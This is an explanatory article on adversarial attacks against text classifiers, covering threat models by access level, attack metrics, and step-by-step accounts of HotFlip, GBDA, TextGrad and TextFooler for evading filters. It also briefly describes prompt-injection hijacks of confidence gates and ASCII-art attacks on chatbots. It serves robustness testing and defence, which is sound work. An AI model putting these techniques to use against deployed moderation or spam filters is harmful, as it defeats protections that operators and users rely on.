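# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers, and what efficient, meaning-preserving attacks demand of defenders

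## What adversarial texts are and what the attacker can see of the model

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, positive or negative reviews, and permitted or forbidden posts. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. An adversarial text is an input altered so that the classifier's prediction becomes wrong, while a human reader still understands it the same way. A spammer who respells "free" to get past a filter is trying to write an adversarial text. An engineer testing the filter will try to write thousands of them to learn how easily it fails before the spammer finds out.

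The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces adversarial examples against spam filters, which were then linear classifiers, back to 2004. Around 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such examples against neural networks, and image classifiers became the standard test bed. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits Jia and Liang with the first attack on neural networks for language tasks, in 2017.

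### The definition and its limits

Write $f$ for the classifier under attack (the target model; many papers say "victim model"), $x$ for the original text and $x'$ for the altered one. The core of the definition is $f(x') \neq f(x)$: the prediction changes. On its own that condition is worthless, since an attacker could meet it by throwing the text away and writing a different one. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, therefore require that $x'$ keep the meaning of $x$, and that the attacker find it within a query budget $B$, the number of inputs the attacker may send to the target for each text. They also cap the share of words that may change. With a threshold for similarity, which many attacks use, the whole definition reads:

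$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{with} \quad \mathrm{Pert}(x,x') \le h, \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x,x') \ge s, \quad Q \le B$$

Here Pert is the perturbation rate, Sim is a similarity score and $Q$ is the number of queries used. Whoever runs the test picks $h$, $s$ and $B$, and a published success rate means little without them. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that letting the attacker replace a word with anything is the simplest and most effective approach. It also tends to produce ungrammatical text that has lost its meaning.

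Liang and colleagues use the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline" from MR, a standard collection of film-review sentences. If a classifier labels this phrase positive but labels it negative after an attacker changes "great" to "grand", the altered phrase is an adversarial text, because a reader finds the same praise in both versions.

If the attacker had written "awful" instead, the prediction would also have turned negative, but correctly. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) give the same warning in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, using the example of a film that goes from great to awful. The edit changes the classifier's output but is useless as an adversarial example, because the true label changes too. They call the missing condition label preservation, meaning that human readers give the altered text the same class as the original.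 The formula doesn't measure this directly. It uses an automatic similarity score in place of human judgment, and that substitution is disputed.

Papers define a successful attack slightly differently, which affects how many successes they count. Zhang and colleagues start from a text that the classifier gets right, $f(x) = y$, where $y$ is the true class, and require the altered text to be misclassified, $f(x') \neq y$. Liang and colleagues require the new prediction to differ from the old one. The two conditions agree whenever the classifier was right about the original text. Where it was wrong, an attack could succeed under the second condition by correcting the mistake, so testers normally attack only the texts that the model classifies correctly.

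An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong class counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must predict a particular wrong class, such as "sport" for an article about banking. Targeted attacks are harder, except when there are only two classes, which makes the two kinds of attack the same.

### Why a small step seldom lands on a word

Much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from images, where a small change is easy to define because pixels are numbers. If every pixel shifts by less than some tiny amount, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier's output may change completely.

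Before a neural network processes a word, it converts the word into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a high-dimensional space. An attacker can calculate which way to move that point to raise the classifier's error. But the words in the vocabulary are isolated points, so a small move from "great" lands where there is no word. Zhang and colleagues list this as the first obstacle to adapting image attacks to text. One workaround is to move every word's point and then replace each word with the one nearest its new position. Xu and colleagues report that one such method produces incoherent text because it replaces every word. Later attacks change one word at a time and stop as soon as the prediction changes.

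Snapping to the nearest word also sometimes reverses a sentence's meaning, because embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as opposites do. Roth and colleagues list "fast" and "slow" as neighbours, and also "English", "American" and "Australian". The usual remedy is counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted using dictionaries so that synonyms move together and merely related words move apart. Liang and colleagues draw their replacements from such a set. Counter-fitting does not help with words that have several senses, because each word still has a single point. The neighbours of "grand" may therefore include words that suit a sum of money better than a performance.

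Changes to text are also harder to hide than changes to images, because a reader can see every changed word but not a slight shift in pixel values. Attacks on text therefore usually aim for changes that do not alter the reader's conclusion and preferably do not arouse suspicion.

### Letters, words and whole sentences

Researchers sort text attacks by the size of the unit they change. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text classifiers, also sorts them by the attacker's access to the model.

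Character changes leave the word recognisable, as when "graet" replaces "great" or a capital I replaces a small l. Roth and colleagues distinguish changes that imitate honest mistakes from changes that use look-alikes. The first kind includes hitting the neighbouring key or writing "acheive", and the second includes writing "cl" for "d" or adding an accent to a letter. Look-alikes are either almost undetectable or glaring, depending on the font.

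Word changes are the most common. The replacement can come from a thesaurus, from neighbours in an embedding space, or from a language model that fills in a blank where the old word stood. The language model uses the rest of the sentence, so its suggestions usually fit better, but it needs more computation. A word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning, as when "terrible" replaces "great".

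Sentence-level changes rewrite the whole sentence. *destroR* uses paraphrase and back-translation, in which a machine translates a sentence into another language and back. The film phrase might come out as "building a single strong line of character interaction". Few words stay in place, but the meaning is arguably closer to the original than it is after many clumsy synonym swaps.

Two texts can have the same meaning but very different spelling. NIST mentions an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The drawing and the word mean the same thing to a person, and NIST puts the semantic distance between the two prompts at zero, even though almost no character stays in the same place.

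### Measuring an attack

Five measures recur in the literature, and the film phrase is enough to compute three of them. The perturbation rate is the share of words changed. Liang and colleagues compute it by comparing the two texts position by position:

$$\mathrm{Pert}(x,x') = \frac{\text{number of positions where the words differ}}{\text{number of words in the text}}$$

The similarity score is usually the cosine between two sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that a separate network, the sentence encoder, produces from the original and altered text. The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per list, but with just two, say $(3,4)$ for the original and $(4,3)$ for the altered phrase, the cosine is $(3\cdot4+4\cdot3)/(5\cdot5) = 0.96$.

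A query is one input sent to the target. If the attacker sends the original phrase once, sends it six more times with a different word missing each time to see which word matters most, and then tries three synonyms for "great", the attacker has made ten queries.

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack need a collection of texts, because on a single phrase each can only be 0% or 100%. Here the success rate is 100% and the accuracy under attack is 0%. Suppose a test set holds 100 phrases, the classifier classifies 90 correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 72 of those 90.

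| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation rate | 1 changed word out of 6 | 17% |
| Similarity score | cosine of the two toy embeddings | 0.96 |
| Queries | 1 + 6 + 3 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 72 out of 90 correct predictions | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 18 still correct out of 100 | 18% |

Accuracy under attack is easy to misread because it depends on both the quality of the classifier and the strength of the attack. It equals the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate, so a poor classifier that starts at 60% and loses 70% of its correct predictions ends at 18%.

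The perturbation rate depends heavily on text length, so a text with a lower rate can have more changed words. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, convert the rates for BERT-Attack, a word-replacement attack from 2020, into word counts. The attack changed 4.4% of the words in long film reviews, which averaged 215 words, and 15.4% in short news items, which averaged 43. That is about 9.5 words per review and 6.6 per news item.

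The rate also doesn't reflect how much a change alters a word or its meaning. Replacing "great" with "awful" gives a rate of 17%, and so does replacing it with "grand" or transposing two of its letters. The formula compares words position by position, so inserting one word at the front makes every later word count as changed. This makes it unsuitable for paraphrases, and papers on sentence-level attacks have to rely on similarity scores or human readers instead.

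Ghosh and Rusert report two average query counts, one over all attacked texts and one over successful attacks only, and they describe the latter as the ideal case. Failed attacks explore more of the text before they stop, so leaving them out understates the number of queries an attack needs. Longer texts also require more queries, because testing the deletion of each word in turn takes one query per word before the attacker makes any adversarial change.

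An attacker can succeed more often by allowing more words to be changed or by making more queries, so comparing two attacks on one measure alone doesn't show which is better. Few comparisons control for this carefully, but Xu and colleagues tuned every attack to the same level of success and then compared the texts on similarity, fluency, and whether people still assigned the original label.

### Four levels of access

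How hard it is to find an adversarial text depends on what the attacker can see of the target. NIST publishes the US government's reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and on November 9, 2026 it released a draft revision, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea, Alie Fordyce, Xander Davies and Maia Hamin. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), it concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out actions rather than only return answers. Comments are open until December 18, 2026, so the wording may still change. The last final edition is from March 2025.

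That edition divides attackers' knowledge into three categories. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that governed training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between.

The white-box and black-box categories are too coarse for a tester, because "black-box" covers both an attacker who receives a probability to four decimal places and one who receives no reply. Grouping attacks by what the attacker gets back from the model is more useful.

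An attacker has the most access when they have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This happens with open-weight models, for example when a company uses a public network as its moderation filter and an attacker downloads the same one. The weights let the attacker compute gradients, which measure how quickly the classifier's error grows as each number in the input changes. Roth and colleagues explain that a single backward pass through the network estimates the effect of any word swap, whereas checking the swaps directly requires running the model on each one. The attacker can do all this without contacting the company, so no query log will record the work.

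Under the NIST wording, that attacker would often not count as white-box, because downloadable weights seldom come with the training data, and NIST lists knowing the parameters but not the training data as an example of gray-box access. Papers on text attacks tend to be less strict. Ghosh and Rusert, for example, define white-box access by weights and architecture alone, which fits these attacks because computing a gradient requires the weights but not the training data.

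With score access, the attacker sends a text and receives a class together with a confidence score. The literature calls this the soft-label setting. A toxicity-scoring service that answers "toxic, 0.93" through a programming interface is a typical case. The attacker cannot compute a gradient but can measure the effect of each word by deleting it:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } w_i)$$

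where $f$ now stands for the probability of the original class. If the film phrase scores 0.94 positive, falls to 0.58 without "great" and to 0.92 without "one", the attacker knows where to start. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes the usual procedure as a cycle of selecting the most influential word, modifying it, and moving on to the next if the prediction holds. NIST also lists methods that estimate the gradient itself from many scores.

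With label-only access, also called the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class. A user who sees their post either appear or vanish has this kind of access to a platform's moderation decision. If deleting "great" leaves the label positive, as deleting "one" does, the attacker cannot tell the two results apart and has to test many altered copies. Liang and colleagues keep a few chosen words fixed, alter the others at random, and count how often the label stays the same. In their demonstration on the film phrase, keeping "great" was not quite enough to hold the prediction, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. The attacker then targets those two words.

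Published figures for the number of queries this takes vary widely. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which covers defences that monitor sequences of queries, says label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. NIST writes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Liang and colleagues compared attacks under a budget of 100 queries. These figures describe different methods, and much of the work behind the NIST figure concerns images, so they don't establish a trend. But a defender who tries to detect attackers by query volume has a much easier job when an attack takes 20,000 queries than when it takes 100.

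An attacker can have even less access than in the label-only setting, which Liang and colleagues call the most restrictive. A mail filter that silently discards messages gives the sender no answer, and the attacker may not even know that the filter exists. The attacker can still craft adversarial texts with full access to a substitute model they control, then send them in the hope that they also work on the target. Success of this sort is called transfer. Some transfer attacks do query the target. NIST describes substitutes that learn from the target's answers, and collecting those answers uses up the attacker's query budget.

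Not all taxonomies include this last case. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) sorts query-based attacks by the feedback the attacker receives, into white-box, soft-label and hard-label, and so omits attacks with no feedback. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* counts transfer as a type of black-box attack, alongside score-based and label-only attacks.

### What "grey-box" means depends on the paper

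"Grey-box" should cover partial knowledge, and *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses it that way. Other papers use it in different, narrower senses. Ghosh and Rusert treat score access as black-box and note that earlier research has called it "grey-box" because the attacker sees probabilities. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency* includes a similar remark.

Xu and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has full access to the classifier while training a generator, a second network that rewrites texts, but no access afterwards. The trained generator produces adversarial texts without querying the classifier, in about a tenth of the time that competing methods needed. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) objects that real attackers lack the access this training requires, since details of a deployed model's weights are hard to obtain.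 The same paper describes grey-box attacks as ones carried out with "limited to no knowledge" of the model, which most of the field would call black-box.

An attacker who once held the model's weights and one who knows almost nothing about the model can both be called "grey-box", because knowledge of a model has many parts (weights, architecture, training data, scores). An attacker can have any of these without the others, or have them for a while and then lose them. To understand a claim about a "grey-box" attack, a reader needs to know whether the attacker ever had the weights, what a query returned, and how many queries the attack used.

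### Whether the attacker knows of the defence

An attacker's level of access to the classifier does not determine whether they know about any defence the operator has added.

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) distinguishes between knowing about a defence and being able to query the model. It studies a related problem in which the attacker writes part of the input and inserts text that names the desired class, without trying to preserve meaning. The defence is a gate that uses the model's confidence to decide when to raise an alarm. At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacker does not know about the gate and inserts something like a fake system note. At the next level, the attacker knows that the gate relies on confidence and adds handwritten claims of certainty, but still cannot query any model. At the highest level, the attacker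 can also query the model's probabilities and search for the combination of phrases that works best.

At the middle level, the attacker knows about the defence but has no access to the model. A sentence in the product's documentation might be enough to put an attacker at this level. The scheme leaves out the reverse case, an attacker who can query the model freely but doesn't know about the gate. Testers simulate that attacker when they run a published attack, unchanged, against a defended model. This test is convenient, but it makes the defence look stronger than it is.

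NIST's 2025 edition instead includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the attack around the defence, in its definition of white-box attacks. This makes sense for worst-case testing, but it overlooks attackers who know about the defence and can't see inside the model.

### Why testers assume more access than the likely attacker has

Hardly any spammers have the filter's weights, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. But NIST says tests with full access to the model are still useful because they show how a system performs against a worst-case adversary and help in judging defences.

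An attacker with the model's weights can compute its scores, and one with the scores can read off the labels, so an attacker with more access can do everything that one with less access can. If a thorough search with full access finds no adversarial text within the limits, then no attacker with less access will find one within the same limits. However, a failed attack with less access doesn't show that an attack with full access would fail. If a label-only attack fails within 100 queries, the defender learns only about that attack with that number of queries, and a more efficient attack next year may succeed with the same number.

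An attacker's access also tends to grow while a classifier is in service. The weights can leak, an interface that returned only labels can start returning probabilities, or the attacker can work out which public model the operator started from. A robustness claim that depends on the attacker's ignorance no longer holds once any of these happens, and the operator may not notice.

More access to the model makes a stronger attack possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the tester has run one, so a white-box test isn't necessarily thorough. The gradient estimate assumes that the classifier's error changes almost linearly near the original text. Roth and colleagues doubt that this usually holds, even though attacks that rely on it usually succeed. A tester who owns the model can also run the score-based attack, with no limit on queries, and count a text as vulnerable if either attack succeeds.

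Worst-case test results are a poor guide to what will happen on an ordinary day. Evasion does occur in the field. NIST cites a study of a commercial, image-based detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The count doesn't show how much the attackers knew about the detector, though they seem unlikely to have had full access. An operator deciding how many human reviewers to hire would want the success rate for attackers who have a realistic budget and see only the model's labels. The worst-case test is needed when an operator is deciding whether to trust a new defence. NIST observes that researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them.

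## Testing with full access: searching by gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the shortcut described earlier, in which one backward pass through the network estimates the effect of every possible swap. Several later white-box attacks were designed to avoid its weaknesses.

### HotFlip: one calculation for every swap

Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. An attacker looks for the edit that raises the loss most. HotFlip does so in four steps:

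1. Run the text through the network (a forward pass) and compute the loss $J$.
2. Run the calculation backwards (a backward pass). This gives the gradient $\nabla_i J$, the slope of the loss, at each position $i$, with one number for each dimension of the embedding.
3. Estimate the change in loss for every position and every candidate replacement, using the formula below.
4. Make the swap with the largest estimate. If the prediction holds, start again from the new text.

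If $a$ is the present character or word, $b$ the candidate, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ their embeddings, the estimate is

$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla_i J$$

The difference $e_b - e_a$ shows how far and in which direction the swap moves the input, and the dot product multiplies that move by the slope of the loss.

The film phrase from earlier has a 94% probability of "positive", so its loss is about 0.06. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, "great" sits at $(1.0, 2.0)$, and the gradient of the loss there is $(2, 1)$. Suppose also that moving the word by $(u, v)$ changes the loss by exactly $2u - u^2 + v$, so that we can compare the gradient's estimate with the true change.

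| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated rise in loss | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| grand | (1.4, 2.1) | 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.74 |
| large | (3.0, 2.0) | 2.0 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4.0 | 0 |

The most effective replacement is "grand", which raises the loss to 0.80 and cuts the probability of "positive" to about 45%, so the prediction turns negative. HotFlip's estimate is highest for "large", which has no effect.

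The estimate follows the slope at "great" in a straight line, but the real loss curves away from that line. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the estimate is close for "grand" but badly wrong for "large", which is farther from "great". In text, even the nearest permitted word may be far from the original.

Trying every replacement would avoid the error but require a forward pass for each one. For a 43-word news item with 30,000 possible words at each position, that means about 1.3 million passes to choose the first edit. HotFlip needs one forward and one backward pass, plus about 1.3 million dot products, which a graphics chip computes as one matrix multiplication.

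Beam search helps when an attack needs several edits. The attacker keeps the $b$ most promising partly edited texts, rather than just one, and extends each of them, computing a fresh gradient every time because one edit changes the effect of the next. With "great" gone, for example, the prediction may depend on "character". Over $r$ edits this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Beam search doesn't correct the error in the estimate for a single long jump. To catch that error, the attacker has to run the classifier on the few swaps with the highest estimates and keep whichever actually raises the loss. In the example, two extra forward passes would have revealed the error in the estimate for "large".

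Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on a network that processes text character by character and sorts items from the AG News dataset into four topics. Using a beam search of width ten and changing at most a tenth of the characters, the attack made the network misclassify more than 90% of the texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed only 4.18% of the characters on average. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from world news to science and technology. Human readers' median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% after the edits.

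HotFlip was much less successful at swapping whole words. In tests on film-review sentences, the researchers required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar embedding, and they left function words unchanged. Under these constraints, HotFlip found successful one- or two-word attacks for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

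### GBDA: optimising probabilities instead of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid the long jump by choosing words only at the end. Their attack, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), adjusts a table of probabilities in small steps, as an image attack adjusts pixels, and then samples texts from it. It targets transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Transformers read text as tokens, each a word or part of a word.

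For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the table is a matrix $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities that add up to one. At the start, each row holds a high number for the original token and zero everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a starting value of 12, the original token has a probability of about 84%.

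Drawing a definite token from a row would break the calculation, because a draw jumps from one token to another and a jump has no slope. GBDA therefore draws a blend of tokens, using a method called Gumbel-softmax:

$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + G_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + G_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

Here $G_{i,j}$ is Gumbel noise, a kind of random noise that makes each draw different, and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose "great" and "grand" are the only candidates and their numbers, including noise, are 2 and 1. At $T = 1$ the blend is 73% "great" and 27% "grand". At $T = 0.1$ it is more than 99.99% "great", which is practically a definite choice. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to real text but makes the gradients less smooth.

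The network accepts a blend because its first layer works on embeddings, and the attack simply feeds it the weighted average of the two words' embeddings. Gradients can then flow all the way back to $\Theta$. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi, y)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\big(1 - R(x, \tilde\pi)\big)$$

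averaged over random draws. Its three terms pull in different directions:

- $\ell$ is the attack term. It measures how far the raw score of the correct class $y$ stands above that of the best wrong class, and it reaches zero once the wrong class leads by a set margin.
- NLL is the fluency term. A second language model rates how surprising each token is after the tokens before it, so nonsense costs more.
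- $R$ is BERTScore, a similarity measure that pairs each original token with its closest counterpart in the new text, using embeddings that depend on the surrounding words. Subtracting it from one penalises drift in meaning.

The two weights $\lambda$ control the trade-off between fooling the model and keeping the text acceptable. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the attack draws up to 100 actual texts from $\Theta$ and stops at the first one the classifier misclassifies.

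That last draw can fail even after the optimisation succeeds, because a blend of tokens may fool the network when no single token in it does. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adds a term that applies the attack loss to the most probable token as well as to the blend. Its attack produces misspellings, which HotFlip cannot do against a transformer because the network does not take single characters as input. The attack splits a vulnerable word into pieces and swaps the middle ones, with penalties for changing the word's length or appearance.

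Another, smaller problem is that a deployed system may split the text into different tokens from the ones GBDA chose. For example, GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", but the system would receive the word "juicy" and split it into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed in this way, with little effect on the attack. They computed their accuracy figures after splitting the texts again.

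The researchers attacked three transformers, Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2, and a two-language model called XLM. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%, with an average similarity score of 0.82. On long film reviews, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 7.6%, with a similarity score of 0.98. The altered texts are fluent, but their meaning can change. In a report on Turkey's talks about joining the European Union, the attack replaced the European Commission with a "eurozone Union" that was negotiating with Barcelona.

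### Fewer changes, and a short list of candidates

GBDA has no hard limit on the number of words it changes, and its table contains more than a million numbers even for a short news item. Two attacks from 2022 each address one of these problems.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, go back to moving the embeddings and snapping each one to the nearest token. Earlier attacks of this kind could change many words in a sentence. The block-sparse attack keeps the number down by penalising the movement $r_i$ of each token:

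$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert r_i \rVert_2$$

The penalty uses the plain length of each token's movement, rather than its square, so that most tokens don't move at all. A squared penalty almost vanishes for small movements, which would let every token drift a little, while the plain length penalizes each additional bit of movement equally. The attack begins with a large $\alpha$, which permits few changes, and lowers it only if the search fails. It also records the texts it has visited, since snapping can return it to the same sentence forever.

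*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) limits both the number of changes and the choice of words. A language model proposes a short list of candidates for each position. The attack then jointly adjusts the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each candidate there. At every step it draws 20 random texts from these probabilities, uses the average of their gradients to update the probabilities, and moves them back into the permitted region, where the expected number of changes stays under the cap. Because the gradients come from real texts rather than blends, TextGrad largely avoids GBDA's problem with the final draw. On film-review sentences, removing the repeated restarts lowered its success rate by only three points from 93.5%, while removing both the restarts and the random draws lowered it to 78.3%.

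The results below are all for AG News and come from papers presented at conferences or published in final form between 2018 and 2023. Where a paper gives accuracy before and after the attack, the success rate is calculated from those two figures.

| Attack | Target model | Success rate | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | character-level network | 98% | not given |
| GBDA | BERT | 97% | 0.82 |
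| GBDA | GPT-2 | 93% | 0.90 |
| Block-sparse | GPT-2 | over 99% | 0.87 |
| GBDA, as Hou and colleagues ran it | BERT | 70% | not given |
| TextGrad | BERT | 75% | not given |

Reported success rates for GBDA against BERT include 97% and 70%. That 27-point gap is larger than most improvements reported in this field. Hou and colleagues trained their own copy of BERT and set the similarity weight to the top of its range because lower weights produced very poor texts.

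The high success rates also include texts whose meaning changed. The block-sparse attack turned a review that gave a restaurant's food 0 stars into one that gave it 1, and replaced "Linux" with "PC" in a technology story. Hou and colleagues asked four people to label 100 film-review sentences that TextGrad had altered successfully. On average, the readers gave the original label to only 43.5%. There were only two labels, so the readers agreed with the classifier's new prediction for more than half of the sentences.

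### Do gradients beat queries?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, state the common belief that white-box attacks usually outperform black-box ones. Someone with the weights can do at least as well as someone without them, since they can also run any black-box search, but particular white-box attacks have not always outperformed black-box ones.

In HotFlip's own comparison, the gradient-based attack outperformed a weak baseline, a black-box attacker that tried random character changes. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran a stricter test in *Searching for a Search Method*. In each of 15 combinations of model, dataset and word list, they held the permitted replacements fixed and varied only the search. One search ranked words by the size of the gradient at each position. Others ranked them by how much the classifier's confidence fell when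 the word was deleted or replaced with a placeholder, which requires access only to the classifier's scores. The score-based rankings matched or beat the gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 combinations.

In one of these combinations, ranking words by gradient did worse than taking them in random order. The target was BERT, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the replacements came from a dictionary called HowNet. The attack succeeded on 68.4% of the texts with gradient ranking, 82.6% with random order and 84.8% with ranking by deletion. A large gradient means that the loss would rise quickly if the word moved in the steepest direction, but there may be no permitted synonym in that direction. In the toy example, where the gradient was $(2, 1)$, a synonym displaced by $(1, -2)$ would have an estimated effect of zero.

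The gradient did save queries. On long business reviews, with replacements drawn from an embedding, ranking by gradient and ranking by deletion both succeeded on about a third of the texts, but the gradient took 55 queries per success and deletion took 189. The saving matters little to a tester who owns the model, because each query uses only computing time. The query counts also leave out the backward passes, and *WADBERT* (2026) warns against comparing such counts directly with black-box query budgets.

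Hou and colleagues offer the clearest comparison because they used the same method to generate candidates for HotFlip, TextGrad and a score-based greedy search. They tested the attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, using sentences from film reviews.

| Search | Access used | Success on BERT | Success on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | gradient | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| Greedy | scores | 87.8% | 91.1% |
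| TextGrad | gradient | 93.5% | 96.5% |

The straight-line estimate did much worse than plain querying, while TextGrad, which uses gradients more carefully, did better than both. But on AG News with BERT, a black-box attack using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing which text to try next, roughly matched TextGrad (74.7% against 74.5%).

There is little recent white-box work on classifiers. When Liang and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks in 2026, the only white-box methods they named were HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad. Newer attacks make limited use of gradients. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) rank the words of a tweet by gradient and then try synonyms in that order. *WADBERT* tests a detector of malicious web requests against a similar attack, which outperformed all four black-box attacks on both datasets. But its targets are strings of web code,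 and the test does not ensure that an altered request would still work. Researchers have also applied gradient search to larger language models, including chat models, but attackers increasingly lack access to those models' weights, as *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025) notes.

### When a failed search looks like a strong model

A weak search harms a defender more than an attacker, because the defender may mistake its failure for robustness. Hou and colleagues ran GBDA against a version of BERT trained to withstand synonym swaps, and the attack succeeded on only 27.7% of film-review sentences. A defender who tested only with GBDA would have concluded that the training blocked nearly three attacks in four. But TextFooler, an ordinary score-based attack, succeeded on 83.5%, and TextGrad on 92.0%.

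Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that an overconfident classifier can easily hide its gradient from an attacker. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3 points, which gives it a probability of 95%. Multiplying all raw scores by ten raises the lead to 30, for a probability that a computer may well round to 100%. The predicted class stays the same for every text, but the slope of the probability with respect to the original lead drops from 0.045 to about a million-millionth, which is too small to guide an attack that follows it. Attacks that query for confidence scores suffer too, because deleting any single word appears to make no difference.

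Raina and colleagues deliberately made a classifier of film-review sentences overconfident. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although its prediction for any given text stayed the same. They then found the same effect in a published training method meant to make models robust, where a detail of the procedure had caused the overconfidence by accident. That model's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5%, but fell to 18.4% once they corrected for the overconfidence.

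A tester who can see the raw scores can correct for this simply by dividing them all by a single number, chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary labelled texts. The tester runs the attack on this rescaled copy, then tries any adversarial texts it produces on the original model. For overconfident models, this removed nearly all of the apparent gain. Models with artificially low confidence needed a slower search for the divisor that made the attack most effective.

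Multiplying the scores by ten can flatten HotFlip's gradients because its loss depends on the probability. GBDA and TextGrad compute their attack terms from the raw scores, before the conversion to probabilities, so their gradients do not flatten in the same way.

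## Testing with confidence scores: ranking words and replacing them

Most attacks that use confidence scores rank the words by deletion, as described earlier, and then replace them one at a time until the prediction changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a simple version of this procedure that many later papers use as a baseline.

### TextFooler, step by step

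1. Send the original text and record the classifier's confidence in the correct class.
2. Delete each word in turn, send the shortened text and record the drop in confidence. If a deletion alone changes the predicted class, add the new class's gain in confidence to the word's score.
3. Sort the words by score and discard stop words, which are function words such as "the" and "when".
4. For the top word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine above 0.7. Discard any that are a different part of speech, or that pull the similarity score of the whole text below a threshold.
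5. Send the text once with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the prediction, keep the one with the highest similarity score and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers confidence the most and go on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier rates this 20-word review 90% positive: "The plot is thin and the jokes are old, but the two leads give a warm and truly funny performance." Deleting "funny" lowers the confidence by 35 points and deleting "warm" lowers it by 22, the two largest drops for any word. Twelve candidates for "funny" pass the filters, and the best, "humorous", lowers the confidence to 66%. Nine candidates for "warm" pass, and "cordial" lowers it further to 44%, so the prediction turns negative.

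| Step | Queries |
|---|---|
| Original text | 1 |
| Deleting each word | 20 |
| Candidates for "funny" | 12 |
| Candidates for "warm" | 9 |
| Total | 42 |

Nine of the 20 deletions are wasted, because TextFooler tests words like "the" and "and" before it discards them.

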